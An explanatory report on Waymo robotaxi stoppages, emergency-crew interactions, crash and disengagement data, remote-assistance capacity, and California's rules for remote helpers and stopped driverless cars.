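Waymo acted sooner when heavy rain flooded streets on November 18. It had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down on Bayshore Boulevard. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several robotaxis had caused traffic jams. Waymo then announced a pause across the Bay Area from November 23, before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco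 Bay Area* (2026).

Waymo has therefore become more willing to take cars off the road, which it did too late in December 2025. But forecasters can predict a storm days ahead, while the substation fire came without warning. An early pause in November does not show that Waymo could park hundreds of cars, many with passengers, in the first hour of a sudden blackout.

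## Stranded cars: safe stops, lost connections and emergency crews

When a remote agent's advice does not get a robotaxi moving, someone has to go to the car. The operator can send its own crew or a tow truck, but a police officer or firefighter is often closer and may need the road cleared before anyone from the company arrives.

### From more advice to a tow truck

The passenger safety plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes what the company does when a trip breaks down. Remote staff can suggest a route, help the car make a multi-point turn, and play messages through its outside speakers, such as one asking the driver behind to back up. If the car still can't drive itself, Waymo can hail another for the passengers and send its roadside crew or an outside towing company. The Event Response Team can also authorise a police officer to drive the car.

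A roadside crew has to get through the traffic that the stranded car is holding up. Operators do not publish their usual retrieval times, and known times from individual cases vary widely. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials, reported that unexpected stops had lasted from minutes to hours. During the December 2025 blackout, a Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to SFCTA.

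### What an emergency crew has to do

In Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers its Jaguar cars, the company gives instructions for police and fire crews. To move a stranded car, they would do the following:

1. Open a door, because the car will not drive itself while one is open. Waymo can unlock the doors remotely, or the crew can break a window if they need to get in immediately.
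2. Contact Waymo by calling its 24-hour hotline, scanning the QR code beside either side mirror, or pressing a button on the steering wheel.
3. Identify themselves and the car, and ask Waymo to authorise manual mode. Waymo may ask for proof of identity.
4. Check that the gears respond, which confirms that the automated driving system is off, and drive the car away.
5. If nobody can drive the car, load it onto a flatbed truck. Towing it on its own wheels can cause serious damage.

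If the crew can't reach Waymo in an emergency, they may use any appropriate means to get the car off the road, though this will probably damage its sensors.

An officer can therefore immobilise the car unaided but needs Waymo's permission to drive it. This makes the car harder for a thief or an impostor to take, but the crew may have to wait for the company to answer, as San Francisco's dispatchers did during the blackout. Fire departments already hold keys to lock boxes on many buildings, and a similar key for robotaxis would remove that wait. Somebody could steal or misuse the key, so it would make sense to let it drive the car only at low speeds.

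### The ambulance in Austin

Early on March 1, 2026, a Waymo car was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. A bystander filmed the next two minutes, and Axios timed the events from the video. A police officer arrived after about 30 seconds, scanned the car's QR code with a phone, then got in and drove the car into a garage.

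The ambulance looked for another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences. The procedure worked about as well as it could, because the officer knew what to do, the phone had a signal and Waymo answered quickly. Even so, moving the car occupied an officer for about a minute and a half during a mass shooting, whereas a human driver could have moved when the bystanders started shouting.

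Philip Koopman told Axios that people are good at muddling through unfamiliar situations, where machine learning is at its worst. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called the blockage "an unacceptable operational failure" and said cars unable to handle sirens and flashing lights in a crisis should come off the road until the company proves they can.

Federal regulators have found more cases, which matters because one blocked ambulance would be weak evidence for withdrawing a fleet. In a letter to developers on July 8, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that the cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. He called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. The letter does not give the number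 of incidents or compare companies.

### Without a data connection

The Austin officer could reach Waymo, and Waymo could reach the car. A power cut or an overloaded mobile network could break either link. Waymo has not published a list of what its cars lose without a connection, but much of it follows from how each function works:

| Function | Without a data connection |
|---|---|
| Detecting objects, steering and braking | Continues, because the sensors, map and computers are in the car |
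| Making a safe stop | Continues, since Waymo says the car needs no human help for this |
| Recognising sirens and emergency lights | Continues |
| Advice from a remote agent | Lost |
| News of closures and areas to avoid | Lost, apart from what the car has already received |
| Calls between the car and Waymo's staff | Lost |
| Remote unlocking and authorisation of manual mode | Probably lost |

A car that loses its connection on a clear road may be able to finish the trip. If it stops, an officer can still open a door to keep it from moving, but calling the hotline may not help if Waymo's staff can't connect to the car. A single network failure could therefore rule out both remote advice and manual driving, so the car would have to be towed.

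After the blackout, Smith asked whether Waymo's cars can use several mobile networks or a connection other than a mobile network. A second network helps if one company's equipment fails, but much less in a blackout, which can cut power to both companies' masts.

Operators also have to decide what a car should do when it loses contact. Pulling over after a few seconds will strand passengers wherever coverage is patchy, but a car that keeps driving indefinitely may need help in the middle of a junction. A reasonable compromise is to drive through short gaps and park if the connection stays down longer, while the car can still choose where to stop.

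Axios reported that Koopman called the blackout "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake" and wants Waymo to hold disaster drills with city officials. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote agents and too few retrieval crews. They also want the plans to account for people who depend on the cars. In an evacuation, parking every robotaxi would clear the roads but leave those people without a way out.

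### When a stop counts as safe

Smith argues that a robotaxi waiting for help in a live lane may belong at Level 3. If a human driver would have carried on, the robotaxi has neither dealt with the situation nor moved somewhere safe, and it depends on a person to do what the software could not. He accepts Level 4 if the car keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a minimal risk condition. He wrote that he did not know which of these Waymo's system does.

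SAE's guidance allows a car to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path. An operator could read this loosely and argue that a car qualifies by braking wherever it ran into difficulty. Smith's proposed minimum standard is meant to rule that out. He also regrets that SAE may change the term to "mitigated risk condition". The new name would suggest an even lower standard, since a stop can reduce a risk without bringing it close to the minimum.

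The argument against a strict floor is that stopping in the lane is sometimes the least dangerous choice. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they responded after a collision. Waymo's Jaguars brake to a full stop when they detect a collision, according to the company's guide for emergency crews.

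A car may also have to stay in its lane if the sensors it needs to check the next lane have failed, or if parked vehicles leave no room at the kerb. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* reports that Morrison classed long stops in a lane as "odd but annoying" behaviour, distinct from more serious problems. But his letter on emergency crews shows that such a stop becomes dangerous when an ambulance is behind the car.

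These are good reasons not to ban stops in live lanes, but they do not refute Smith's argument. His test is what a human driver would do, and a careful driver would also stay put with an injured person under the car. He does not specify the minimum standard in his post on the blackout. A workable version might require a car to leave the lane whenever it safely can, keep clear of junctions and fire-station exits, and limit how long it may wait for help. That would help the people stuck behind the car more than relabeling it Level 3.

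### On the trolley tracks in San Diego

A railway crossing is one of the worst places for a robotaxi to stop. Citing the San Francisco blackout, San Diego's transit agency warned California that Waymo's cars might block its trolley tracks. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff rejected this as a ground for protest because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars drive safely. On August 14, they approved Waymo's updated safety plan, in which the company says it designs its cars to avoid stopping on tracks, even in heavy, slow traffic.

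Three months later, on November 17, a driverless Waymo got stuck on the tracks at a crossing in downtown San Diego. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through a gate arm to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. This account is based on press reports, and no regulator's findings support it. There is no report of a train hitting the car.

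If a train was approaching, breaking the gate was the right decision. Rail-safety groups advise trapped drivers to do the same. Stopping on the tracks was the more important failure, and it is unclear from the available account why the car stopped there or whether a remote agent was involved.

### Out of charge on July 4

During the July 4 gridlock in San Francisco, some robotaxis ran out of power, a problem that neither remote advice nor manual mode can fix. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show and blocked it for hours. Lurie wrote to the state that the cars were already struggling with the growing traffic before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, they had stopped in travel lanes, and the gridlock trapped the city's shuttle buses.

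*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that one resident was stuck in the traffic for two hours. According to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026), some drivers got out to shout at the Waymos but found nobody inside. Waymo's staff and local authorities, mainly the fire department, took several hours to reach and clear the cars.

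A robotaxi standing still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. Waymo's Jaguars have a 90 kWh battery. If these systems drew 3 kW, an illustrative figure, a half-charged car could stand for 15 hours and one with 10% charge for 3 hours. A jam of a few hours should therefore drain only cars that were already low. Waymo has not disclosed how much charge the cars had. If they were low, the company could prevent a repeat by charging such cars before a big event.

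A drained car is also much harder to remove. An officer can't drive it away, so it needs a flatbed truck, which has to get through the same jam.

One stopped car can also hold up the cars behind it. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that the cars sometimes travel in a long line, and if the first can't handle a situation, "the rest turn into paperweights". Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other large events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. Lurie wants every operator to prove that its cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic before it deploys them at major events.

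### Who clears the road

San Francisco's complaint predates the blackout. In a 2023 presentation, Nicholson and colleagues reported that the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year. They said an officer directing traffic can't safely leave the junction to talk to a remote adviser about one car. They also noted that a fire can double in size in a minute. At that rate, it would grow to eight times its size during a three-minute delay.

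By March 2026, the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, had warned that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo and called this untenable, according to Futurism. City officials told the hearing on the blackout that removing the cars was not their responsibility. Waymo apologised for the disruption, acknowledged the city's position and agreed that the system relied too much on emergency crews, SFCTA reports. The company cited its new hotline training and triage system, but would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

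That concession settled the principle, but not who pays or how quickly Waymo must arrive. San Francisco officials later told NHTSA that they were seeing "backsliding" after earlier improvements, according to AI Directory, a news-summary site and therefore a weak source. Morrison has sided with the crews, saying that people arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people" (TTNews, 2026). In July, a San Francisco supervisor proposed fining companies whose cars impede an emergency response (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

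Training takes up public employees' time too. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, at over 150 agencies. If each session took an hour, that would add up to about 17 years of full-time work for one person. GHSA, which represents state road-safety offices, also offers a free online course on Waymo's cars. San Francisco complained in 2023 that its crews needed separate training for each company. A common procedure for stopping, unlocking and driving any robotaxi would reduce the time spent on training.

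Smith argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of driverless cars. Local News Matters notes that the cost of this help is hard to work out. Waymo could reply that crews also clear broken-down cars with human drivers, and that its own cars save crews work by having fewer injury crashes. But most human drivers can move a working car when a fire engine needs to pass. San Francisco could record how long its crews spend on each stranded robotaxi and bill the operator for the time. Waymo would pay little if its cars rarely needed moving. If they often did, the charge would give the company a reason to station its own roadside crews closer.

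## What incident and disengagement data show

San Francisco could bill Waymo for stranded cars only if it had a reliable count of them, and no public record provides one. Four sets of data cover parts of the problem:

| Data | What they count | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports | Switches to human control during testing | Driverless passenger service |
| NHTSA crash reports | Crashes | Miles driven, and incidents without a crash |
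| CPUC stoppage filings | Stops that needed outside help | Waymo treats its regular figures as confidential |
| Waymo's crash comparisons | Injury and airbag crashes per mile | Stoppages and freeways |

### Disengagement reports

In California test reports, a disengagement is a switch from automated to human control because of a failure or for safety. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers December 1, 2024 to November 30, 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group citing the DMV's data, says Waymo logged 3,346,708 of those miles, Zoox 1,213,646 and Nuro 157,561.

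Companies do not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, as Waymo's driverless taxis do. Platform Aeronaut's index of state filings lists roughly 62 million miles of passenger service in the same twelve months, almost all of it by Waymo. The disengagement reports therefore cover about one in 20 of the miles Waymo drove in California.

Companies also decide for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. In its first report, in December 2015, Google wrote that its test drivers took over many thousands of times a year, mostly as a matter of routine, but it reported 341 disengagements. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the number of disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things.

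Companies give a cause for each disengagement, but counting only the entries that mention construction or signals can miss relevant cases. Google attributed three of its 341 disengagements to construction zones and one to an emergency vehicle. It filed 119 under "perception discrepancy", which could include a car that failed to recognise a row of cones.

Nuro recorded 244 disengagements in 2025, or one every 646 miles, compared with one every 2,044 miles in 2024. Consumer Watchdog presents this as a bad sign for the company, and it may be, but disengagements can also become more frequent when a company moves its tests to harder streets or tries new software. The DMV says it did not design disengagement reports for comparing companies.

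A request for remote help is not a disengagement, because the automated driving system stays in control. A company may have to report a disengagement if a test driver takes the wheel after five seconds behind a delivery truck, but not if a driverless car waits behind the same truck for five minutes for a remote agent's advice.

In February 2026 the DMV proposed replacing these reports with other measures, and it updated its regulations on April 28, according to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026). The most relevant proposal would require companies to report immobilised vehicles in both driverless testing and passenger service. Another would require them to report hard braking during tests, but only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, which would leave out many of the streets where delivery drivers double-park.

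### Crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it. The order covers both testing and passenger service.

The raw number of reports is a poor guide to safety. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, explains why. Its researchers removed hundreds of redundant records from the reports for 2021 to 2024. They then removed about a quarter of the remaining records, including cases where the automation was off or no real crash took place. Of the 736 crashes left, they judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% to the police. Before a 2025 amendment, a company had to report a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

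Many reported crashes are very minor. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or fixed objects, every vehicle involved changed speed by less than 1 mph. California's passenger-service filings also include many minor crashes. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* counts 266 Waymo collisions in the last quarter of 2025, or 7.1 per 100,000 trips. Based on the mileage Platform Aeronaut lists, that is one collision every 93,000 miles. Waymo has a crash with any reported injury about once every 1.5 million miles.

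Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. It concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

Companies do not have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that the other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for Tesla or Zoox. Incident reports can also leave out a remote agent's role, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco red-light case.

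California's separate collision reports are also incomplete. The Frisc found that Waymo had told the DMV about a collision with a raccoon but not about a six-car crash in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, which killed a person in another car and damaged the Waymo. The omission may be due to the DMV's rules, which require its detailed collision form only from companies in its testing programme. A crash in regular passenger service may therefore not appear. NHTSA's reports are the better record because they cover both testing and regular passenger service.

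### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Estimated number avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
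| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% fewer | 87 |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 86% fewer | 56 |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 82% fewer | 36 |

To make the comparison, Waymo does the following:

1. It takes its own crashes from the reports to NHTSA, leaving out those in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was legally parked.
2. It divides the number by its driverless miles.
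3. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and total mileage from the same counties, excluding freeways.
4. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.
5. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

The human rate is based on crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which matters because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits a human-driven car has the same rate, because only the robotaxi counts toward its fleet's record. If Waymo divided human crashes by human miles instead, the robotaxi would look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

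The allowance for unreported crashes makes a smaller difference. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers when the allowance is included. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this allowance for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

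The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. A count that small is uncertain, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is nearly nine crashes, which would still be an 85% reduction. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the result.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a different objection in Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so older miles may not describe the current system. Earlier totals from Waymo (2026) and its June update help to test this:

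| Miles driven through | Million miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than 170 | 82% | 92% |
| March 2026 | More than 220 | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 82% | 95% |

Waymo drove more than a third of the miles in the first half of 2026. The overall reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%, so the reduction over those newer miles must have been similar. This is good evidence that the software did not get much worse on city streets, but it doesn't cover releases installed after June.

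The method has passed peer review, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo employees did much of that work, so the IIHS study is the more useful check. It used about 50 million driverless miles and 64 police-reportable crashes. Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, and the injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

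The two analyses appear to differ more in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Much of the gap could come from IIHS's inclusion of crashes that only damaged property. Waymo's weighting for dense areas also raises the human crash rate it uses for comparison, and the two studies cover different periods. Waymo's advantage in the city is therefore clearer for injuries than for crashes in general. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

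Waymo also sorts its crashes by type, and the reductions vary widely:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury crash, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Airbag crash, head-on | 13 | 9 |

A car that stops without an obvious reason risks being hit from behind. Waymo reports that its cars have 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than human drivers, so stoppages have not cancelled out the benefit. This is the smallest reduction it reports for any type of injury crash, though the category does not show which vehicle hit the other.

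The head-on figure is the most relevant to oncoming-lane passes but the least conclusive. If Waymo's cars had head-on crashes exactly as often as human drivers, there would be about a 17% chance of seeing nine or fewer head-on crashes. In some of the nine, a human driver may have crossed into the Waymo's lane. The data, including the 82% reduction in injury crashes, do not show whether Waymo's oncoming-lane passes are safe or dangerous.

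### Stoppage filings

California has the most detailed rules for counting stuck robotaxis. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a stoppage event as one in which the car stops, can't proceed without outside help, and stays stopped longer than a set time. That time is 30 seconds for fleet totals and two minutes for reports on individual events. Remote advice and visits from roadside crews both count as outside help.

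For each stop of two minutes or more, the company must report the time, the place and how the stop ended. It must also say whether the car blocked a travel lane, bike lane, crosswalk, intersection, transit vehicle or fire station, and whether it was within 7.5 feet of a railway. The fleet totals include the average and median time to resolve a stop and the number of cars that somebody had to remove.

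Stoppage time starts when the car first stops, even if that stop was routine. A car that waits 90 seconds at a red light and then 30 seconds for an agent's advice counts as a two-minute stoppage. This makes some events look worse than they were for the drivers behind.

Before the commission adopted the rule, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox asked it to count only cars that someone had to fetch. That would have reduced the total for the December 2025 blackout from 1,593 to about 62. San Francisco, by contrast, suggested that it could be useful to report every call for remote assistance. The commission chose a definition between the two. It was right to reject the companies' version, which would have left out a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then drives off.

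Companies file stoppage data every quarter, but the public can't see how often Waymo's cars stop. Waymo released its blackout total voluntarily and told the commission that doing so did not waive its confidentiality claim over the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. Platform Aeronaut notes that companies may redact whole tables while the commission reviews such claims. It publishes trips and mileage through June 2026 but no stoppage counts.

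The blackout total of stops is hard to interpret without an ordinary day to compare it with. The outage multiplied such stops by 32 if Waymo's cars normally had 50 in the same area and hours, but only doubled them if they normally had 800. The city's reports suggest a sharp increase, but they depend on complaints. San Francisco's Traffic Management Center keeps a log of "unplanned stops" that began with such complaints, according to Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026).

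Complaints to Waymo are a weak substitute too. Waymo received 13 complaints per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker, but the state's complaint categories range from blocked lanes to customer service. A driver stuck behind an empty car may never complain. A bill in Congress, H.R. 4376, would require companies to publish their driverless miles and unplanned stops, according to SFCTA.

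### How injuries can be rare and stoppages common

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency crews and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Both can be true because crash rates measure only collisions.

In the blackout, for example, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area. If each drove 100 miles that day, which is probably an overestimate, they would be expected to have 0.06 injury crashes in total at Waymo's usual rate. The fleet could therefore have 1,593 stoppages in an afternoon and evening and most likely add nothing to the injury count.

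Waymo's cars could have few injury crashes and still stop often, and caution might contribute to both. At four million miles a week, Waymo's rate amounts to about three injury crashes a week, while human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. If the cars also had 1,000 stoppages a week, a made-up figure for illustration, that would be one every 4,000 miles.

Avoiding a dozen injury crashes a week easily justifies the delay from most stoppages. This reasoning doesn't hold when the delayed vehicle is an ambulance, because crash comparisons don't count patients who die because help came late. No public data show how often stopped robotaxis cause such harm.

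The crash comparison also excludes freeways, so it can't show whether a car will stay out of a closed freeway lane. Reimer told Sataua that as robotaxis expand, they will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. A company could meet that standard for public acceptance on average and still have one serious fault that justifies a restriction.

### How often the cars ask for help

None of the seven companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars get remote help. The office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It is especially concerned that Tesla gave no figure, because Tesla's remote agents may drive the cars.

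Cruise disclosed more in 2023, after The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The company told CNBC that its cars had a remote assistance session every four to five miles. An agent was in session for 2–4% of the time a car was on the road, and Cruise had about one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Those figures imply that the average agent was busy 30–80% of the time. Some sessions began before it was clear that the car needed help.

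Waymo's public figures set a limit on its own rate, since its cars drove about 340 miles for every hour of an agent's work in early 2026. If an agent spends h seconds on each request and is busy for a share u of the time, the average distance between requests is

miles per request = 340 × h / (3,600 × u)

| Time per request | Share of time busy | Miles per request |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 100% | 0.8 |
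| 30 seconds | 100% | 2.8 |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 5.7 |
| 1 minute | 50% | 11 |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 23 |

If requests take 30 seconds on average, Waymo's agents can answer at most one every 2.8 miles of driving, and at that rate they would be busy all the time. If requests take a minute and agents are busy half the time, they answer one every 11 miles. The average Waymo ride accounts for about 10 miles of driving, including the empty miles, so that would be roughly one request per ride.

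These estimates assume that all 70 agents on duty answer requests from cars and that each request takes one agent. In practice, some agents have other duties, so requests must be rarer than estimated. The handling time is the weakest input. If agents needed only 8 seconds per request, the limit would be one request every 0.8 miles.

The calculation doesn't give a minimum rate of requests. Waymo's agents may spend most of an ordinary shift waiting, because an operator needs spare agents for busy periods. If they were busy only 5% of the time and spent 30 seconds on each request, the cars would need an answer every 57 miles.

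It also leaves out requests that the car resolves before an agent answers, which Waymo says are the vast majority. If these make up 80% of all requests and take none of the agents' time, a car that gets an answer every 11 miles sends a request about every 2 miles. A company could truthfully publish either number as its request rate.

If Waymo's cars had needed answers as often as Cruise's had remote assistance sessions, each agent would have handled about 76 requests an hour, or one every 48 seconds without breaks. Agents could keep up if the answers were quick, but they would have little spare capacity for a busy evening. Waymo's cars therefore probably take up less of an agent's time per mile than Cruise's did in 2023.

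Engineers can reduce requests for remote help by making the software better at interpreting a scene or by letting it proceed at lower confidence, so a low request rate is not always a good sign. The rate would be much more informative alongside the rate of wrong answers from remote helpers and the number of mistakes the cars made without requesting help.

### Counting failures per encounter

Miles are a poor denominator for rare situations. A car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a dark signal, and a fleet that moves to quieter suburbs will have fewer stoppages per mile even if its software hasn't improved. A better measure is the number of failures for each blocked lane, closed lane, dark signal or directing officer that the cars meet. Because a car can err by moving or by stopping, each error needs its own count:

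| Encounter | Moves when it should stop | Stops when it should move |
|---|---|---|
| A parked vehicle blocks the lane | Pulls out without enough clear road | Stays behind it after a safe gap appears |
| Cones close the lane | Drives into the closed lane | Stops in an open lane beside the cones |
| The signal is dark | Enters out of turn | Stays at the line after its turn comes |
| An officer directs traffic | Moves before the officer releases it | Ignores a signal to go |

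The operator would also have to define a failure precisely. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. If a failure means that someone had to fetch the car, there were at most 62, or under 1% of crossings. If it means any stop of two minutes or more, there were at most 1,593, or about 23%. The true figures are lower because not all of those cars were at dark signals, but the upper limit is about 25 times as high under the second definition.

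Encounters are hard to count because a car that fails to recognise a closed lane will not record that it met one. Its logs would therefore omit the failures that matter most. The operator could compare its cars' routes with road agencies' records of closures and have people review a random sample of video.

Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty. If a car fails at a proportion p of encounters, the chance of no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

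p ≈ 3/n

If Waymo's cars met 1,000 closed lanes and entered none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 closures a week would enter about three of them each week. With one failure in 1,000 encounters, the upper limit rises to 4.7 in 1,000, and with two, to 6.3.

The rule assumes that every encounter is a separate test of the same software. A major update can weaken that assumption because old results may not apply to the new version. Cars that meet the same closure on the same night are also likely to get it right or wrong together. Suppose 1,000 successful approaches involved only 20 different closures, and the software either always succeeds or always fails at a given closure. The evidence then amounts to 20 tests, and the software could still fail at up to 14% of closures.

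## What the law requires of remote helpers and stopped cars

California's rules cover who may help a driverless car, how fast the company must respond to emergency crews, and what it must report when a car gets stuck. They set no limit on how often cars may fail at closed lanes or dark signals. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of the rewritten rules on April 28, 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately, while others are phased in.

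The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the definitions and the rules for remote staff. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends those staffing rules to commercial service. The California Public Utilities Commission separately regulates passenger service through safety plans and its own reports on stopped cars.

### Who may help a car in California

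The regulations set separate conditions for remote assistants (their term for remote agents) and remote drivers:

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Not required | Required |
| Driving licence | Valid | Valid, and held for three years |
| Driving record | No condition | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
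| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of task |
| Fatigue | No rule | Company must assess the risk and explain how it will reduce it |
| Working hours | No limit | Limits for heavy trucks only |

The DMV first proposed permits for both remote drivers and remote helpers, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. The final rule requires them only for remote drivers. The DMV told a committee of the California State Assembly that a foreign driving licence counts, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can keep helping cars in California.

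The regulations require training on the automated driving system, the agent's tools and how to escalate difficult cases, but they do not list traffic law. An agent with a foreign licence could therefore qualify without studying California's road rules, though Waymo says it teaches them.

The two roles are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. The regulations define the driving task to include classifying objects and planning manoeuvres, as well as steering and braking, which supports Koopman's view that some agents do part of the driving. But the agent in the Austin school-bus case better fits the definition of a remote assistant, which expressly covers a person who gives information to a car that can't manage a situation. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department rewrote both definitions to match SAE's after companies objected to its earlier wording.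 Tesla's staff in Austin, who may steer a car directly, would need permits to do the same in California.

The regulations set no minimum number of agents. A company has to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many agents must be available at a given time. It could do this and still have too few agents in a blackout, but the DMV would at least have a plan to compare with what happened.

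### The data link and the emergency line

A driverless car must have a data link through which it can request help and report its location and status. The company has to monitor the link continuously and use a redundant communications network. The redundancy requirement partly answers Smith's question about whether Waymo's cars depend on a single mobile network, but the regulations don't specify how long the backup must keep working in a power cut.

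They don't limit latency either. A company that applies for a permit, or for certain changes to one, must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The safety case must include the average and maximum latency and describe how the company tested its operations with those delays. The DMV should therefore eventually receive Waymo's maximum latency, which the company left out of its letter to Markey.

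The duties towards emergency crews come from a 2024 state law, AB 1777, which followed complaints from San Francisco's public-safety officials. Since July 1, 2026, a company running driverless cars has had to:

- answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds, with staff who know the car's situation;
- let officials near the car reach such staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device;
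- have remote staff who can immobilise the car, make it move as an official directs, or allow the official to move it;
- order its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message from officials.

Companies should need few staff to meet the phone rule. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times in about five hours during the December 2025 blackout. If calls arrived at random and each took three and a half minutes, fewer than 1% of callers would have to wait with three people answering. A very small team could therefore have prevented the shortage that kept one dispatcher on hold for most of 53 minutes. The queue of cars waiting for agents was much longer that night, and the regulations set no deadline for answering a car.

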